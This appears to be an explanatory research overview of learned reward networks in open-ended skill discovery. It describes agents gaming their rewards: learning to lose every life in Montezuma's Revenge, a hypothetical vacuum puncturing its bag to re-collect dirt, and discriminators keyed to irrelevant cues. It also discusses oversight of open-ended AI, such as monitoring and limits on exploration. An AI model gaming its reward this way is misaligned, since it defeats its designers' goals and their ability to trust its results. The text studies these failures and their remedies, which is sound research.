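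When the true reward is known, as in a simulated benchmark, researchers can also measure how far the learned reward is from it without training a policy. Comparing raw values would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the values but not the best policy. Measures such as EPIC and STARC remove differences of this kind before comparing the two functions. A distance averaged over ordinary states can still miss the blocked camera, and the method can't be used when nobody can write down the true reward.

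### What refitting corrects in the loop

Meier and Mujika's reward network stays frozen within each round, so a policy has plenty of time to find the network's errors. Clipping limits the reward from an error to *a* per step, but as the blocked camera example shows, a policy can learn to exploit an error even if it yields no more reward than the real goal.

If a policy reaches a state where the reward network's output is wrongly high and stays there, that state becomes common among the next negative samples. The refit then lowers its reward, and the archive helps keep it low. VICE corrects such errors in the same way. The correction is less urgent in the loop because the agent has no task to fail. A high output far from all the samples usually occurs at a state the agent has rarely or never visited, so going there still counts as exploration. However, the round may produce an uninteresting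 skill, which stays in the collection after the refit has corrected the reward.

Refitting doesn't correct a false peak that the policy never reaches, because that state never appears among the negatives. If reward rises towards a posture the agent cannot hold, the agent may try to get as close to it as possible, round after round. Random actions from there might lead to more useful states, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

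An output that is too low can also persist. If the network gives a new posture no reward because it resembles a familiar one, training doesn't push the policy toward it. Refitting the network can raise the reward only if random actions produce the posture often enough for it to stand out among the positive samples.

Two recent experiments suggest that refitting the reward model helps but is not enough by itself. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on real robots, continuing to train the reward model improved results. But in language-model experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, policies carried over between rounds did poorly in later rounds, even though each round used a new reward model. The policies had become less random, which made it harder for them to recover from behaviour that an earlier reward model had wrongly favoured. Resetting the policy's last layer, as Meier and Mujika do, reduces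 that risk, although they did not design the reset to prevent exploitation.

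## When the samples reward the wrong thing

A reward network can fit its samples perfectly and still reward something nobody wants. Refitting it doesn't help, because the problem is how the program chose the samples, and it recurs whenever the program chooses them the same way.

### The life counter

The screen in *Montezuma's Revenge* shows how many lives the player has left. Meier and Mujika found that when the agent's observations included this counter, it first learned to lose all its lives and only then started to explore the room.

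This follows from the formula for the best output. Random actions often move the character into the skull or off a ledge, so many screens from the random phase show a reduced life counter. A policy that stays near the start seldom loses a life, so most of its screens show a full counter. The table groups screens by the counter alone, and its shares are illustrative. The later refit happens after the agent has learned to lose every life.

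| Refit | Counter | p₊ | p₋ | p_all | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.64a |
| First | Reduced | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50a |
| Later | Some lives left | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −a |
| Later | Zero | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.05a |

After the first refit, the agent earns half the maximum reward at every step with a life missing, wherever it is. Lost lives don't come back, so losing one early earns this reward until the episode ends. The next policy learns to lose a life quickly, and its screens become negative samples. Random actions from those screens lose more lives, and the reward shifts to lower and lower life counts until it reaches zero lives.

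From then on, every random phase starts with no lives left, so screens with lives left appear only among the negative samples, and the network's best output for them is −a. If the agent reached a new ledge with lives left, the network would probably give that screen a low score too, because every training screen with a similar life counter had a target of −a. Among screens with no lives left, the reward depends on the agent's location, and exploration can begin.

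As a result, the agent spent the first 100 to 200 steps of each 500-step episode losing lives, and once it had none left, its next mistake ended the episode.

Meier and Mujika solved the problem by cropping the counter out of the image. A screen just after a lost life then looks much like one the policy has already visited, so it receives little or no reward. This simple fix required someone who knew what the counter meant and that losing lives was a bad thing to learn, so it is a small exception to their claim that the method works without prior expert knowledge. Cropping also leaves the agent indifferent to losing lives and unable to see how many remain.

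The same thing could happen whenever random actions easily cause a change that the agent cannot undo. At the desk, an arm moving at random might knock the pencil case onto the floor, where the arm cannot reach it. Images of a desk without the case would fill the positive set, and the next policy would learn to push the case off the desk. Nobody could crop the case out of the images, because the task depends on it.

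### Traps and the exit the agent never tried

Meier and Mujika also built a maze with two traps. The agent can cross the line into a trap only once per episode, so an agent that enters must stay there until the episode ends. Their loop got stuck in one of the traps and made no further progress.

Each episode starts outside the traps, so a new policy could lead the agent elsewhere, but the program always takes its random steps from wherever the latest policy ends. Once the policy ends inside a trap, the random phase collects new positive samples only from inside that trap. After a few rounds the policy has visited every cell there, so the reward inside the trap disappears, and unexplored cells outside never appear among the positives. In the T-shaped maze, by contrast, random steps could lead back along the arm the agent had just explored.

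Meier and Mujika compare this behaviour to depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another. The behaviour also explains why their *Montezuma's Revenge* agent explored only one of the two exits from the first room. Once the policy regularly went through one door, the random steps started in the rooms beyond it and were unlikely to lead back to the other. The life counter causes a similar problem, since random actions can easily lose a life but rarely regain one.

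Meier and Mujika suggest better backtracking or several search points. A version that needs little extra compute would have one sampling episode in ten follow a randomly chosen older skill. If half of the older skills end outside the trap, about 5% of the positives will come from outside it. That could be enough, because even a few positives can give an unvisited cell the full reward. The older skill would also have to guide the next policy, since the latest skill would lead it back into the trap. This follows from the loss and the sampling procedure, but Meier and Mujika did not test it.

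### Irrelevant features

A discriminator can also separate positive from negative samples by details unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. As in GAIL, the demonstrations were the positive samples and the agent's own images were the negatives.

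In one task, a robot arm had to lift a red block. When a blue and a green block that the arm could ignore were added, the discriminator memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration. It could then recognise a demonstration from those positions, whether or not the arm had lifted anything. The agent could not control where the blocks started, so its actions had little effect on its reward.

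Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode. The arm has hardly moved by then, so a discriminator that can tell the demonstrator's early frames from the agent's must be using irrelevant details. If G is the ordinary GAIL objective, TRAIL maximises

G(demonstrations, agent) − G(early demonstration frames, early agent frames).

The second term applies only while the discriminator labels at least half of the early frames correctly. It makes the discriminator unlearn any cue already visible at the start.

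The table gives the approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training, out of a possible 200. Both methods also stop an episode when the agent seems to be succeeding, so that few successes become negative samples. Image changes are random alterations to brightness, cropping and similar properties.

| Method | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, with image changes | 165 | 30 |
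| TRAIL, with image changes | 155 | 180 |
| GAIL, without image changes | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL, without image changes | 165 | 10 |

TRAIL therefore needs the image changes when there are extra blocks. Two further tests support the explanation. GAIL did much better when the blocks in the agent's training episodes started in positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use those positions to tell the episodes from demonstrations. With random starting positions, GAIL's discriminator gave outputs close to 1 for the training demonstrations but classified 25 held-out demonstrations as agent episodes.

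The problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first the discriminator can distinguish positive from negative samples by whether the block is in the air, but once the agent lifts it reliably, only irrelevant differences remain. General restrictions on the network don't solve this, because it needs the red block's position to give a useful reward. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead proposes training the discriminator to rely on features whose connection with the labels holds beyond the training set.

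In Meier and Mujika's loop, the positive and negative samples come from the same episodes, so the network cannot separate them by starting position. But in the maze, the negatives come from steps 1 to 200 and the positives from steps 201 to 250. If the observation included a clock, the network could separate them perfectly by time, and the agent would receive the full reward in the last 50 steps whatever it did. Refitting would never correct this, because the next negatives would again come from the first 200 steps.

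Their observations contain no clock, but a battery gauge on a real robot could have the same effect. TRAIL's approach might help too. The designer could record the robot standing still for a whole episode and train the network not to distinguish late frames from early ones.

### Comparison with a hand-written reward

A person can read a hand-written reward function before training and delete any line that rewards the agent for losing lives. Nobody can find such a rule in a reward network by reading its thousands of weights, and Meier and Mujika discovered the problem from what the agent learned.

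A hand-written reward also stays the same throughout training, so scores from different rounds are comparable. In the loop, a state that earns the full reward in round 10 may earn nothing in round 12. An agent that collects the maximum at every step gets the same return in rounds 1 and 40, although the later task is much harder. A rising return shows that the agent is learning the current skill, but measuring progress across rounds requires another measure, such as the number of maze positions visited. Scoring each policy with all the stored reward networks would also give comparable results, though only for tasks the loop has already set.

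Someone who writes a reward by hand has a goal in mind, even if the formula captures it badly, so people can compare the agent's behaviour with that goal and correct the formula. The loop's reward is based only on which states were new and within reach, so it counted losing lives as success.

Even so, a hand-written reward can be correct but too sparse to guide the agent. Żołna and colleagues trained an agent on the true task reward, which was 1 for each step with the task complete and 0 otherwise. The agent also had the 100 demonstrations in its memory. It learned to lift a block but failed on the other three main tasks, which were stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. TRAIL reached the demonstrator's level on all four without using the task reward.

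The formula can also be wrong. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt. It might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

### What a supervisor can change

The simplest measure is to choose what the reward network can see. Meier and Mujika cropped the life counter out of the image in their main experiment, but they do not report a full comparison with the uncropped image. A supervisor could also hide the counter from the reward network alone, so that the policy could still see it and be more careful on its last life, though this remains untested.

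If the feature has to stay visible, the supervisor can filter the positive samples with a short rule, for example by removing every one in which the agent has lost a life or the pencil case has left the desk. But removing a sample doesn't give it a low target value, so the network's output for similar images could still be high.

Keeping such images as permanent negatives is safer, but adding them to the archive may not be enough. Suppose images of the fallen pencil case make up 60% of the positives, 1% of the archive and none of the current negatives. The network's best output for them is then a(0.60 − 0.01)/(0.60 + 0.01), or about 0.97a. If the forbidden images instead have their own term in the loss, with a target of −a and the same weight as the other terms, the best output is a(0.60 − 1)/(0.60 + 1), or −0.25a, which is clipped to a reward of zero.

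The forbidden set also has to cover the different kinds of failure. If one kind of fall makes up 5% of the positives but only 1% of the forbidden images, the network output that minimizes the loss for that fall is still 0.67a. Giving the forbidden term ten times the weight lowers this to −0.33a. These values follow from the loss, and Meier and Mujika tested neither permanent negatives of this kind nor the filter.

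Clipping also gives a forbidden state a reward of zero, so the agent loses nothing by passing through it on the way to a reward. If the agent should avoid the state altogether, the supervisor can subtract a hand-written penalty after clipping. The penalty has to outweigh the reward that the agent can reach through the state. After the first refit in the life-counter example, a lost life earns the agent 0.5*a* per step. With γ = 0.99, this is worth up to 50*a* over a long episode, so a single penalty of *a* would make almost no difference.

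A penalty large enough to work keeps the policy away from the penalised states, so they don't become common among the negatives, while random actions keep adding them to the positives. The network would then go on giving them a high reward in every round. A penalty therefore works best alongside permanent negatives, although this too is only a deduction from the procedure.

Researchers have tested human feedback with other skill-discovery methods. In April 2026, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, described a system in which a person watches short clips of the agent. The person either names the type of behaviour, such as running or jumping, or marks the clip as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent receives

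r = r_explore + r_diverse + w · r_relevant,

where r_relevant is the logarithm of the predicted probability that the agent is showing the type of behaviour assigned to its current skill. The weight w starts at 0 and rises to 1 as the labels come in.

Most clips show nothing relevant. With random selection, only 2% of the labels for a simulated hopper went to relevant behaviour. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore use the label predictor to choose clips evenly across the relevant types, which raised the share above 50% for all four simulated robots. They also argue that labelling clips works better than comparing pairs of them when there are many types. In a navigation task with up to 16 target regions, a comparison-based method covered the regions much worse once there were four or more, while the label-based method continued to work.

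Their main experiments used up to 1,400 labels, but even with 40, the skills performed better without further training than those learned by ComSD, which uses no human feedback. The comparison favours the labelled method because a program generated the labels from the reward functions of the test tasks. In a small test, the researchers gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes and obtained similar navigation skills. Their labels differed from the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because the hand-designed reward used to simulate labels did not match their judgement.

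In Meier and Mujika's loop, a person could watch a few clips from the random phase before each refit and move unwanted ones to the permanent negatives. A single check after the first round might have caught the problem with the life counter. The labels would need to separate harmful behaviour from merely useless behaviour, because the single label "irrelevant" does not distinguish them.

### Rewards written as programs

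Another approach replaces the reward network with readable code. Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, use a language model to write short Python programs that serve as rewards. Each program contains a success condition and an ordered list of prerequisites. The program for making a stone pickaxe in a survival game checks whether the agent has wood, then whether it has stone, then whether it is near a crafting table. If a check fails, the agent's current task becomes the earlier skill that meets that prerequisite. Once all three checks pass, the agent earns its reward by making the pickaxe.

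Like Meier and Mujika's loop, CODE-SHARP keeps adding tasks just beyond what the agent can do, but its tasks come from the language model rather than from random actions. A copy of the agent then trains on each promising candidate program, which enters the collection only if the success rate rises by more than five percentage points.

Mistakes in these programs are easy to see and repair. One program for killing an orc warrior sent the agent into the dungeon before it had made a stone sword. The language model wrote a version that made the sword first, which clearly improved the success rate. In a long experiment, the average success rate of all the programs improved this way rose from 24.3% to 41.0%.

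CODE-SHARP's agent had a median success rate of 94.8% on 22 achievements in the game Craftax-Classic. Two earlier methods that also use language models to propose goals, ELLM and OMNI, reached 8.1% and 15.8%. The averages were closer, at 67.2% for CODE-SHARP, 39.8% for ELLM and 39.2% for OMNI, because CODE-SHARP did badly on some simple achievements. For example, it defeated a zombie in 13.5% of episodes, while ELLM did so in 97.3%. In a larger version of the game, CODE-SHARP's agent scored 50.5 on a set of long tasks. An agent trained on the game's own rewards and then fine-tuned for each task scored about the same, at 47.9.

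Writing a reward as readable code helps people catch a bad reward only if someone reads it. In CODE-SHARP, a language model judges whether a proposed skill is correct, feasible and new, and a later test measures only whether the agent can learn it. A program that rewarded losing lives could pass both checks, though a person reading the roughly 90 programs from the long experiment would probably notice it. In that experiment, Bornemann and colleagues also kept the agent's health above a minimum so that episodes wouldn't end early. Like cropping the life counter, this was a change people made to the setup because the agent died too easily.

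The method needs structured information about the environment, such as its source code or a list of objects and their properties. Neither exists for a real desk, so someone would again have to build software to find the pencil case and notebook in the camera image.

### Safety of open-ended learning

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search is hard to control because the designer influences its results only indirectly. They distinguish between what the designer wants, the incentives built into the search, and what the resulting agents come to pursue. The life counter is a small example of a gap between the first two. Meier and Mujika wanted useful skills, but their procedure rewarded states just beyond the agent's reach. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest research directions, including human guidance of the search, but offer few confident recommendations.

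Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that a safety check on such a system goes out of date. They define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing results that become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning about it. Someone who had approved the first ten skills would therefore know little about the safety of the fiftieth. They propose, but do not test, continuous monitoring, limits on how far exploration may go from behaviour known to be safe, and limits on how much may change at each step. Monitoring would be fairly easy in Meier and Mujika's loop, because it finishes one policy before creating the next reward, so a person could inspect each skill before the next one starts.

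Sheth and colleagues are mainly concerned with language-model agents that have tools and long-term memory. They acknowledge the opposing arguments that open-ended search can improve safety by finding unusual test cases, and that strict limits might remove the creativity that makes it useful. The risks are much smaller for Meier and Mujika's agents, which acted only in games and simulations.

The risks would be greater on a real robot, because the training loop discovers bad states by visiting them. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark in which a search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Permanent negative samples would not be enough to pass it, because they can stop the reward from favouring crashes but do not restrict the random actions that collect the next samples.
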